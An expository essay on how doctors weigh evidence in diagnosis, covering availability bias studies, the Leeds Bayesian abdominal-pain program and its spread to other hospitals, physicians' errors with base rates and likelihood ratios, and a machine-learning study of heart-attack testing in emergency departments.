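*Availability bias* means overestimating how likely something is because examples of it come easily to mind. For a doctor, those examples are often recent patients. Giving them some weight is reasonable, since a case of an infectious disease may be the first sign that the disease has become more common. But Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* that chance determines which rare cases a doctor meets, so personal experience can distort a doctor's sense of how common diseases are. They also cite evidence that such experience influences real decisions about prescribing and childbirth.

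Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested how recent cases affect diagnosis in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). In Rotterdam, 36 internal medicine residents first judged the diagnoses suggested for six written cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the others. First-year residents did better on the look-alikes, averaging 2.03 compared with 1.42 on the others.

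Chance could have produced much of this pattern, since there were 18 people in each year and both differences were close to the usual threshold for significance. Another experiment, reported in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, supports the second-year result. In it, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases resembling the other.

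Larger experiments have given the theory less support. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) used Mamede's method with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States and found no significant effect of the earlier cases.

Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), including Norman, also found no evidence in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* that a similar earlier case makes people more likely to give its diagnosis. They wrote cases containing five features of one disease and five of another, so that even a small influence should have been enough to change the diagnosis. Before seeing these, medical students, emergency medicine residents and staff physicians read clear examples of one disease or the other, some with matching patient details. With no related earlier case, participants gave the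 first of the two diagnoses 47% of the time. After a matching example of that disease, they gave it 36% of the time. If anything, the example made them less likely to choose it.

The earlier cases did help students name one of the two supported diagnoses. Students did so 73% of the time without a related earlier case and 84% to 94% of the time with one. Reading about either disease apparently reminded them of both. Residents and staff physicians named one of the two 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement.

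Monteiro and colleagues suggest that ECGs and skin lesions require such close attention that people match them to past cases on only a few details, whereas a balanced written case encourages experienced doctors to consider both diseases. They also suggest that a single past case influences a doctor less if the doctor remembers many. Both explanations are plausible, though neither has been tested directly here. The banker result therefore shows that one irrelevant resemblance can mislead doctors, but it gives a poor estimate of how often this happens.

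### Whether a second look repairs the error

Looking at a case again might correct an error caused by a misleading memory. In the 2010 experiment, the residents returned to the four look-alike cases and systematically reviewed the findings. The second-years' average rose from 1.55 to 2.03, most of the way to their 2.19 on the other cases. But the first-years, whom the earlier cases had not misled, also improved, from 2.03 to 2.31. So some of the second-years' gain probably came simply from having a second attempt at a hard case.

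Reflection helped less in *Think Twice*, a study by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues that involved no misleading earlier cases. After a Swiss specialist examination, 167 physicians diagnosed eight difficult cases and then reconsidered each one. Some only reread the case, while others wrote down the evidence for their diagnosis, against it, or both. Average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 out of 1, and the type of reflection made no significant difference.

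Other attempts have had mixed results. Norman describes an experiment in which students who started with pattern recognition and then checked the features systematically were about 10% more accurate at diagnosing skin disease. But in the 1991 skin experiments, arguing for alternative diagnoses before choosing one did not change the effect of a similar earlier case. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) found that when people read ECGs designed to mislead them, neither a checklist for spotting bias nor one for recalling relevant knowledge reduced errors overall. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct mistakes caused by availability bias.

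How quickly a doctor reaches a diagnosis also doesn't show whether it needs a second look. Staal and colleagues found that residents took an average of 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. Telling doctors to slow down would mostly delay correct diagnoses.

Knowledge of the diseases seems to offer better protection. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, randomly assigned 91 Brazilian residents to practise distinguishing either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. The residents compared the findings for and against each diagnosis, then checked their answers against experts' answers. A week later, the researchers showed them a potentially misleading case from one of the two sets of diseases. On new cases that resembled it, residents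 who had practised with that set scored 0.40 out of 1, and the others scored 0.24.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) examined knowledge that residents already had. Across all 62 residents, the earlier cases had no significant effect. But the half who knew less about the distinguishing features repeated the earlier diagnosis in an average of 0.97 of the four look-alike cases, compared with 0.35 for the half who knew more. The two halves had similar clinical experience, and both spent about 79 seconds on each look-alike case.

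## The Leeds abdominal pain program: Bayes' theorem moved to other hospitals

A doctor can give one memorable case, such as the banker's, too much weight. A computer can count hundreds of cases and weight them equally, and by the early 1970s several research groups had programmed computers to apply Bayes' theorem to such counts. Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built one of the first of these programs to reach clinical practice. They designed it to diagnose acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began within the past week.

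The program held figures from earlier patients' records for how often each symptom and sign occurs in each of seven conditions. It contained no physiology. Six of the conditions were diseases: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer and diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The seventh was non-specific abdominal pain, the label for pain that usually goes away without anyone finding a cause. Surgeons most need to tell appendicitis from non-specific pain, because they remove healthy appendices if they operate too readily, and an inflamed one may burst if they wait too long.

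### How the program combined symptoms

The headache calculation multiplied the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of a single cue. The Leeds program did the same for many cues at once, drawing on a form with about 36 items. For a condition $D_k$ and cues $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the rule is:

$$P(D_k \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) = \frac{P(D_k)\,\prod_{i} P(c_i \mid D_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} P(D_j)\,\prod_{i} P(c_i \mid D_j)}$$

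The numerator multiplies the base rate of the condition by the probability of each cue in patients who have it. The denominator adds up the same product for all seven conditions, which makes the seven probabilities sum to 1. Dividing one condition's probability by another's cancels the denominator, leaving the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio per cue.

In the program's first trial, 28.0% of patients had appendicitis and 49.0% had non-specific pain, so the odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain were 28 to 49, or 0.57. Suppose tenderness in the lower right of the belly is four times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain. (This ratio is made up, as are the other likelihood ratios in the worked examples below.) Finding tenderness then raises the odds to 2.29, which is a 70% probability of appendicitis if the patient must have one of the two conditions. If the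 doctor also finds guarding, a tensing of the belly muscles under the examining hand, and guarding has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 6.86 and the probability to 87%.

Adding logarithms gives the same answer as multiplying ratios. The natural logarithm of the prior odds is −0.56. Tenderness adds 1.39 and guarding adds 1.10, for a total of 1.93, which is the logarithm of 6.86. In this form the program is a score sheet on which each cue adds a fixed number of points for or against a diagnosis.

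### Counting the same evidence twice

Giving each cue a fixed number of points is correct only if the cues are independent given the disease. Among patients with appendicitis, those with tenderness must be no more likely than the rest to have guarding, and the same must be true among patients with non-specific pain. That seems unlikely, because people tend to tense their belly when pressing on it hurts, whatever the cause.

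The exact rule uses a different ratio for the second cue, which takes the first into account:

$$\frac{P(c_2 \mid c_1, D)}{P(c_2 \mid c_1, \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose that among patients with tenderness, guarding is only 1.2 times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain. The two cues together then multiply the odds of appendicitis by 4.8 instead of 12, and its probability is 73%. The program's 87% is too high because it counts most of the evidence from guarding twice, once as tenderness and once as guarding. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, note that this simple method, often called naïve Bayes, is known for overconfident predictions for this reason.

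In the example, appendicitis leads with or without the double counting, so a test that scores only the top diagnosis would not reveal the error. Double counting does more harm when cues conflict, since three overlapping signs of one disease can outweigh a single strong sign of another. Double counting also harms calibration. In the first trial the program gave the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7%, but this average doesn't show whether the diagnoses it rated at 90% were correct nine times out of ten.

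Later researchers tried to remove the assumption of independence. Gammerman and Thatcher (1991), in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, used statistical tests to pick out the symptoms most relevant to each disease and estimated probabilities without treating them as independent. Logistic regression, a more common remedy, sets the points for all the cues together, which allows for overlap between them. When Liu and colleagues compared published tools for abdominal pain, they found no clear advantage for logistic regression over naïve Bayes, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either method. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, recalls that researchers in the early years found the choice of method less important than the relevance of the data.

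### The trial at Leeds

The first trial covered 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds during 11 months of 1971. The researchers gave the program the findings that the registrar (a middle-grade surgeon) recorded on first seeing each patient, and did not show the program's answers to the surgeons. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation.

The program's top diagnosis was correct for 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior surgeon to see each patient was correct for 242, or 79.6%, despite often examining the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis 6 times, compared with 27 times for the senior surgeons.

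Eight of the program's 25 errors were unavoidable, because the patients had conditions that weren't on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a perforated bowel cancer. (Two more patients counted as errors because the doctors could not agree on what to enter.) The formula always divides a total probability of 1 among the seven listed conditions. Suppose a patient's findings occur in 1 in 10,000 people with appendicitis and 1 in 100,000 with non-specific pain. Neither condition explains the findings well, but appendicitis explains them ten times better, so with the Leeds base rates the formula gives it a probability of 85%, as if the case were fairly typical.

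The calculation does contain a sign that something is wrong, because the denominator of the formula would be unusually small. A program could raise an alarm when this happens, but any exact combination of 36 items is rare, so its designers would have to work out how small a value is suspicious. Doctors also struggle to notice when a script does not fit, and the senior surgeons correctly diagnosed only one of the same eight patients, although they could write down a diagnosis that was not among the seven.

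According to Hasman, the program performed worse when its developers added conditions such as gynaecological disorders to its short list. The list limited the program less at Leeds than it would have in many other places, because only 2.6% of the trial patients had a condition outside it. In a worldwide sample of 10,320 hospital admissions that Liu and colleagues reproduce, about 17% of patients did, so even a perfect program with the same list could not have exceeded 83% accuracy there.

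Collecting data on hundreds of patients takes a long time, so some researchers hoped to use doctors' estimates of the probabilities instead. The Leeds group tested this on 472 patients by running the program with real frequencies and with clinicians' estimates. Hasman reports that performance fell significantly with the estimates. Liu and colleagues give two results from this study for appendicitis: 120 of 121 cases recognized, probably with real data, and 111 of 121, probably with estimates. The formula was the same both times, so the program's success at Leeds depended on accurate counts as well as on Bayes' theorem. The result also suggests that experienced doctors don't know these frequencies accurately, or at least can't state them as numbers.

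### The program in other hospitals

Doctors in Copenhagen and at several British hospitals tried the program during the 1970s. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported the largest study, which covered 16,737 patients at eight hospitals in England, 4,075 of them seen before the hospitals introduced the system and 12,662 afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient diagnosed correctly 45.6% of the time before and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

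Part of the gain in accuracy came from doctors giving a diagnosis for more patients. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients without one fell from 14% to 2%. Accuracy also rose among patients who did receive a diagnosis, from about 53% to about 67%.

In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) used 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals and reached the opposite conclusion, that systems based on Bayes' formula had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. A program for abdominal pain was correct in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56% to 62%. The clinicians were correct in 65% of cases at all three hospitals.

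Adams and colleagues measured how well doctors diagnosed before and after their hospitals adopted a package of forms, a computer and feedback, while Sutton measured how often the program was correct compared with doctors. Both results can be right, because a program that is less accurate than its users may still help them, for example if using it makes them examine patients more thoroughly.

Adams and colleagues also reported the program's own accuracy. Its top diagnosis matched the final one in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases for which they knew both. This was far below the 91.8% of the first trial, even though two of the eight hospitals were in Leeds. By then the program used data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. Adams and colleagues thought the lower results understandable because more junior doctors had taken part. That could affect the program's accuracy as well as the doctors', since the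 program relies on whoever examines the patient to detect signs such as guarding.

Sutton's conclusion about Bayes' formula goes further than the evidence. The Scottish results show that particular sets of stored figures, applied to findings as those doctors recorded them, gave worse answers than the doctors. The formula needs correct frequencies as input and can't supply them. For appendicitis alone, the difference was also small. Liu and colleagues report that the program recognized 444 of 547 cases and unaided doctors recognized 442, though the program raised false alarms in 12.5% of the other patients and the doctors in 9.5%.

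### Forms and feedback

Before using the program, a doctor had to fill in a structured form listing the questions to ask and the signs to look for. At four of the eight hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to separate the form's effect from the computer's. Initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone, and to 64.8% with forms and a computer. When doctors also received monthly-style reports on their own performance, they averaged at least 68% at every hospital. On these figures, the form alone produced about half of the total gain.

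Liu and colleagues found only one randomized trial of the program's effects on patient care, by Wellwood and others, in which 40 doctors saw 5,193 patients. Doctors with no aid admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital. The admission rate was 38.2% with forms, 38.5% with forms and the program, and 34.2% with forms, the program and monthly feedback meetings. The forms and the meetings apparently reduced admissions, while adding the program to the forms led to no further reduction.

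This trial is probably not independent of the eight-centre study. Its unaided doctors saw 1,610 patients, 689 of whom were admitted. Adams and colleagues list almost the same figures (1,611 patients, 689 admitted) for Whipps Cross Hospital in London before it had the system. The other three groups total 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, exactly the Whipps Cross figures for the later period. If these are the same patients, the unaided group came from an earlier time, and other changes at the hospital could explain part of its higher admission rate. The comparison between forms alone and forms with the program doesn't have this problem.

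The Leeds group had noticed early on that taking part in a trial changed how surgeons worked. de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during their trial, then rose again towards its old level after the trial ended in August 1972. They suggested that constant feedback and the discipline of communicating with a computer had helped. The reversal suggests that the surgeons had worked more carefully while somebody was checking, rather than permanently learning to diagnose better.

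Sutton's review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) concluded that researchers should concentrate on structured data collection and feedback rather than the computer. According to *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), seven health districts in north-west England began a trial of the system in 1987, and after a year only two still used it routinely. Hasman blames the five minutes it took per patient, which was too long for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients a day.

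### Correcting for a new base rate

Tools for diagnosing abdominal pain generally performed better at the hospitals that developed them than elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared the tools by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool on new patients at the hospital that developed it than at other hospitals. It was also about three times higher when the developers did the testing than when others did, so some of the apparent loss at other hospitals may be due to overly favorable results in the original studies.

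Hasman gives two reasons why the Leeds program was hard to move to other hospitals. Referral policies differ between hospitals, which changes the base rates, and doctors in different places understood the same terms differently. Only the first problem has a simple mathematical remedy.

That remedy is the new prior that Castro and colleagues recommend. Applying it doesn't require going back to the patient's symptoms, because one can divide the old prior out of the old answer:

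$$P_{\text{new}}(D_k \mid c) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(D_k \mid c)\;\dfrac{P_{\text{new}}(D_k)}{P_{\text{old}}(D_k)}}{\sum_{j} P_{\text{old}}(D_j \mid c)\;\dfrac{P_{\text{new}}(D_j)}{P_{\text{old}}(D_j)}}$$

Here $c$ is all the patient's cues together. With two conditions, the new posterior odds are the old posterior odds multiplied by the new prior odds and divided by the old prior odds.

At Whipps Cross, in London, about 6% of the patients had appendicitis and 69% had non-specific pain, so the prior odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain were about 0.09, compared with 0.57 at Leeds. For the patient with tenderness alone, the Leeds figures gave posterior odds of 2.29. The corrected odds are 2.29 × 0.09 / 0.57, or about 0.36, a probability of 27%. Non-specific pain is therefore much more likely than appendicitis for this patient at Whipps Cross, although the same finding made appendicitis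 the leading diagnosis at Leeds.

The table shows the same calculation for two other groups of patients described by Liu and colleagues. The last column is again based on the assumptions that the patient has one of the two conditions and that tenderness has the made-up ratio of 4.

| Patients | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Prior odds | Appendicitis, given tenderness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds trial, 1971 | 28.0% | 49.0% | 0.57 | 70% |
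| Worldwide hospital admissions | 28.1% | 34.0% | 0.83 | 77% |
| UK admissions through an emergency department | 18.9% | 53.7% | 0.35 | 58% |
| Whipps Cross | 6.2% | 68.7% | 0.09 | 27% |

The correction cannot add a condition missing from the program's list, because the program gave that condition no probability to adjust. It also fails when referral changes how common a finding is among patients with each disease. If family doctors refer only people with tenderness on the lower right, every patient who arrives will have it, whether they have appendicitis or non-specific pain. The likelihood ratio for tenderness in the hospital will then be 1, whatever it was in the community.

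A difference in base rates cannot explain the program's results at Whipps Cross. If the program's figures stay the same, it gives the same answer to the same findings however common appendicitis is, so a new base rate alone would not change the share of appendicitis cases it recognizes. That share fell from 84 of 85 in the first Leeds trial to 82 of 130 in Wellwood's. Giving the program a lower prior for appendicitis would make it miss more cases, but it should also have reduced false alarms. Instead, they rose slightly, from about 4% to 5% of patients without appendicitis. Either the Leeds result was partly luck, or the findings that doctors entered were related to the disease differently at Whipps Cross.

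Differences in how doctors use words could produce such a change. Suppose doctors at Leeds record guarding in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with non-specific pain, a likelihood ratio of 4. At another hospital with the same base rates, doctors write "guarding" whenever a patient flinches, recording it in 80% and 40% of these groups, a ratio of 2. The correct probability of appendicitis for a patient with guarding there is 53%, but the program still gives 70%. Because the base rates are the same, the correction multiplies the odds by 1 and does not change the error.

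The Leeds group had foreseen part of this problem. Hasman says they checked every item for disagreement between observers, dropped those that clinicians interpreted very differently, and defined the rest precisely. But the definitions were useful at other hospitals only if doctors there learned them. Hasman warns that using the program where terms have other meanings "may also become dangerous", and reports that other hospitals had to train their clinicians before they could use it well. A hospital could instead re-estimate the likelihood ratios from local patients whose final diagnoses are known, but this would repeat much of the work of building the program.

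## How doctors weigh evidence: probability questions and heart-attack testing

The Leeds program gave worse answers when its developers replaced real frequencies with clinicians' estimates. Doctors might still use such frequencies well in practice, since a person can weigh signs sensibly without being able to put the weights into numbers. Researchers have tested this by asking doctors for probabilities in surveys and by studying hospital records of which patients doctors chose to test.

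### The false-positive question

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked physicians about a test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of people without the disease test positive. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, if the doctor knows nothing else about that person.

The prior odds are 1 to 999. The question leaves out the test's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, so suppose it is 100%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.00 / 0.05, or 20, and the posterior odds are:

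$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{1.00}{0.05} = \frac{20}{999} \approx 0.02$$

That is a probability of about 2%. The missing sensitivity figure doesn't justify a high answer, because a less sensitive test would make the probability even lower.

*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that only 18% of the physicians gave the right answer, while 45% said 95%. That is the share of healthy people who test negative, which answers a different question. Manrai and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2014 with 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of them answered 2%, and *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (Greenspun, 2015) quotes the finding that 27 answered 95%. These proportions are nearly the same as in 1978.

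In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 American primary-care practitioners, most of them doctors, a version of the question that stated the test's sensitivity. The practitioners' median answer was again 95%. The typical answer among 414 family physicians in Istanbul was also 95%, according to *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*.

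Percentages cause part of the difficulty. In a mammogram problem reproduced in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. *Natural frequencies* present the same facts as counts from a single group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 8%.

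In 1998, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer tested physicians with both formats. The physicians were right in only 10% of cases with percentages and in 46% with natural frequencies. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* also cites the 10% result. A 2015 systematic review, *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, found five studies in which natural frequencies made health professionals' estimates more accurate.

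Johnson and Tubau explain that counts shorten the calculation. The 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare cancer is, so the reader can ignore the base rate and divide. Doctors who succeed in this format have compared two counts correctly, but they might not think of the base rate unprompted. However, doctors meet patients one at a time, and their memories of those patients could act as rough counts like these.

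Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems, all in percentages, and asked how sure they were of their answers. Between 65% and 93% of answers to each problem were wrong, and participants were often confident in their wrong answers. On a score that combined accuracy with confidence, physicians did not significantly outperform students. Specialists and senior physicians did outperform residents, but that comparison involved only 19 people against 11. Half the problems required almost exactly the right number, so an answer that was off by a few percentage points could count as wrong, just as an answer of 95% would.

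### Wrong starting points and wrong adjustments

Morgan and colleagues also described four ordinary patients and asked for the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Dividing a respondent's odds after the test by their odds before it gives the likelihood ratio they applied, knowingly or not. The table compares the median answers with what research supports.

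| Disease and test | Before the test: practitioners | Before the test: evidence | After a positive result: practitioners | After a positive result: evidence | Likelihood ratio applied | Likelihood ratio in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% | 44.3 | 13–33 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |
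| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% | 9 | 9 |

Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimation to the starting probabilities, which were too high in all four cases. In the pneumonia case, practitioners cut the odds to about a third of their earlier value after a negative X-ray, which is what the evidence supports. But because they had started at 80%, they still put the probability at 50%, when it should have been between 10% and 19%. Nearly three-quarters of them would still have prescribed antibiotics.

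Practitioners made a large error of the other kind with the stress test. If they had started from their own estimate of 10% and applied the highest published likelihood ratio, they would have reached about 23%, not 70%. With mammograms, they reacted too strongly to a positive result and typically not at all to a negative one, which should have cut the odds to a quarter or less.

Doctors may do somewhat better in a clinic than these answers suggest. More than half of the respondents were still residents, and respondents can take a written case as a hint that the patient has the disease, since otherwise there would be little reason to ask. Even so, the errors vary too much for a general habit of ignoring base rates to explain them.

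### Base rates without arithmetic

Gill, Sabin and Schmid (2005) defended doctors in *Why clinicians are natural bayesians*, arguing that clinicians reason in a Bayesian way whenever they list possible diagnoses and revise the list as findings come in, even though they use no numbers. *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* accepts this argument but acknowledges that few clinicians, if any, do formal calculations and that some don't know how common the diseases are.

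The argument needs evidence that doctors give extra weight to common diseases, which is hard to obtain. Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, criticize two studies that other researchers often cite as such evidence. In one, doctors' estimates of the probability of pneumonia were higher when the symptoms predicted it better. But the doctors could have made such estimates from the symptoms alone, and their estimates were much too high. In the other, family practitioners rated common diseases as more likely than rare ones, but the symptoms in those cases may have fitted the common diseases better.

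Rottman and colleagues compared doctors who disagreed about how common a disease was. They asked 68 residents in Chicago to judge how likely several diagnoses were in each of five ambiguous cases, and then to estimate how common each disease was on their hospital's general medicine service. For 21 of 27 diagnoses, residents who thought the disease was more common also tended to think the patient was more likely to have it.

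This is evidence that base rates have some influence, but a very small one. Both quantities were on a logarithmic scale, so residents who followed Bayes' theorem exactly, and who agreed about everything except the base rate, would have produced slopes close to 1. The 27 slopes averaged about 0.04. Imprecise answers and disagreement about the symptoms would lower the slopes, so residents may use base rates more than this suggests. The order of the questions could have raised the slopes, since a resident who had just judged a disease likely might then have rated it as more common.

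Residents estimated how common the diseases were, and their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the hospital's records. The estimates were no more accurate in the third year of residency than in the first.

### Fitting a formula to a doctor's decisions

Judgement analysis avoids asking doctors for base rates or likelihood ratios. A researcher gives a doctor many cases described by the same cues, records the doctor's judgement of each, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce those judgements:

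$$\hat{J} = b_0 + b_1c_1 + b_2c_2 + \dots + b_nc_n$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is the predicted judgement, and each weight $b_i$ measures how much the judgement changes with cue $c_i$. If the researcher also knows which patients had the disease, a second regression gives the weights that best predict it. Comparing the two sets of weights shows which cues the doctor relies on too much or too little.

The formula can fit well even if the doctor never adds anything up. Suppose a doctor tests only patients who have chest pain and are over 50, and sees equal numbers of patients with both features, only chest pain, only the age feature, and neither. The best-fitting sum adds half a point for each feature and subtracts a quarter. Patients with both features score 0.75 and the rest score 0.25 or less, so a cut-off at 0.5 reproduces every decision. But the doctor only checked two conditions, and could have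 stopped after the first if the patient had no chest pain.

Paul Hoffman, who proposed such models of clinical judgement in 1960, called them "paramorphic" because they can reproduce a judgement without describing the mental process behind it. The weights can also be uncertain. If most patients who are sweating also have chest pain, a formula that relies on either cue will predict the doctor's decisions about equally well.

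The Leeds program actually added up points, but the same kind of formula would also fit the decisions of a doctor who combined independent cues by Bayes' theorem, and those of many doctors who match patients to illness scripts. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether clinicians who revise their judgements as evidence arrives are deliberately using Bayesian reasoning or reasoning less systematically. Judgement analysis can't settle that question, but it can show whether decisions give cues the right weight.

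### Heart-attack tests in an emergency department

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, using machine learning to estimate what the decisions should have been. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. At each visit, doctors had to decide whether to test the patient for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart.

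The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on X-ray. A patient may first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Doctors ordered one or both tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later had a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, which was the study's definition of a positive result.

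Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict positive results from 16,405 items of information available at the start of the visit, including age, main symptom, past diagnoses and earlier laboratory results. They then applied it to patients outside the training data. Among tested patients, about 1% of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk had a positive result, compared with 55% of the tenth with the highest. Many low-risk patients had therefore undergone a costly and sometimes invasive test that was very unlikely to help them. They estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, although the average for all tests was under $90,000.

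Doctors also did not test many of the patients whom the model rated as high-risk. Even in the highest-risk group, only 38.3% had a test. But nobody knows what a test would have found in the others, and their doctors had information that was not in the model, such as how ill a patient looked and the new ECG. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced ten times as many positive results as doctors had actually found. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECG data for the patients who had it, predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had been right to think that many of these patients were safer than the model predicted.

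Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart damage from blockages diagnosed late among untested patients over the next 30 days. Widely used clinical rules call for considering a test when the risk of such events reaches 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. But it was 15.6% among those whose risk would have put them in the top tenth of tested patients, and 6.8% among those who would have been in the next tenth. These two groups made up less than 1% of untested patients, but their doctors had apparently missed a high risk.

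Among high-risk untested patients, those who had no ECG still had an event rate of 4.3%, and those who had not had the standard blood test for heart damage had a rate of 6.6%. Frailty probably doesn't explain why the patients without an ECG went untested, because doctors who recognized the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

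Differences between emergency shifts provided a further check, because some shifts tested more patients than others and patients arrived on them largely by chance. Extra testing had no significant effect on deaths overall. But among the highest-risk fifth of patients, those who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those on the shifts that tested least, a reduction of about a third.

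That effect may be too large to take literally. In one comparison, 19.9% of high-risk patients were tested on the shifts with the most testing and 16.8% on those with the least. With a gap that small, most of the extra tests would have had to save a life to produce that effect. A different statistical model puts the rates at 32.3% and 5.8%, which would mean about one life saved for every ten extra tests. The shift results support the claim that doctors missed patients who needed testing, but they don't show precisely how much harm this caused.

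Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found both unnecessary tests and untested high-risk patients in records of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States, so the general pattern was not unique to one hospital. These insurance records had no ECG results, so the researchers could not check as thoroughly whether doctors had good reasons for their testing decisions.

### Too few cues, and too much weight on chest pain

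To find out why doctors made these errors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of increasingly complex risk models. The model that best predicted whether a test would find a blockage used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted whom doctors tested used only 49. Doctors gave most of those 49 variables roughly appropriate weight, so their errors came partly from leaving out other relevant information.

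As with any judgement analysis, this doesn't show that doctors consult 49 variables. A doctor who matched patients to a good illness script might make decisions that a 49-variable formula predicts well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also warn that when variables overlap, the method's selection among them is somewhat arbitrary, so the difference in complexity is more reliable than the list of variables.

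The weights doctors used were roughly appropriate, but chest pain was a clear exception. Patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms in general, and slightly too much to age and other demographic facts. They gave too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs, which take longer to read and are less striking.

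Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors overweight symptoms that are typical of a blockage. In the psychological theory they draw on, a doctor who sees symptom $M$ does not use the correct probability of a blockage $B$, but multiplies it by a factor that grows with the symptom's likelihood ratio:

$$P(B \mid M) \times g\!\left(\frac{P(M \mid B)}{P(M \mid \text{not } B)}\right)$$

Bayes' theorem already includes that likelihood ratio in $P(B \mid M)$, so the doctor in effect counts the symptom twice, much as the Leeds program did with overlapping signs. In the emergency data, the 7% of patients with the highest risk from typical symptoms were 16.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than their overall risk warranted.

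Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this evidence suggestive. Doctors might test patients with chest pain for reasons other than misjudging the probability of a heart attack. For instance, a missed heart attack is harder to defend in court if the patient complained of chest pain.

### Birthdays and triage notes

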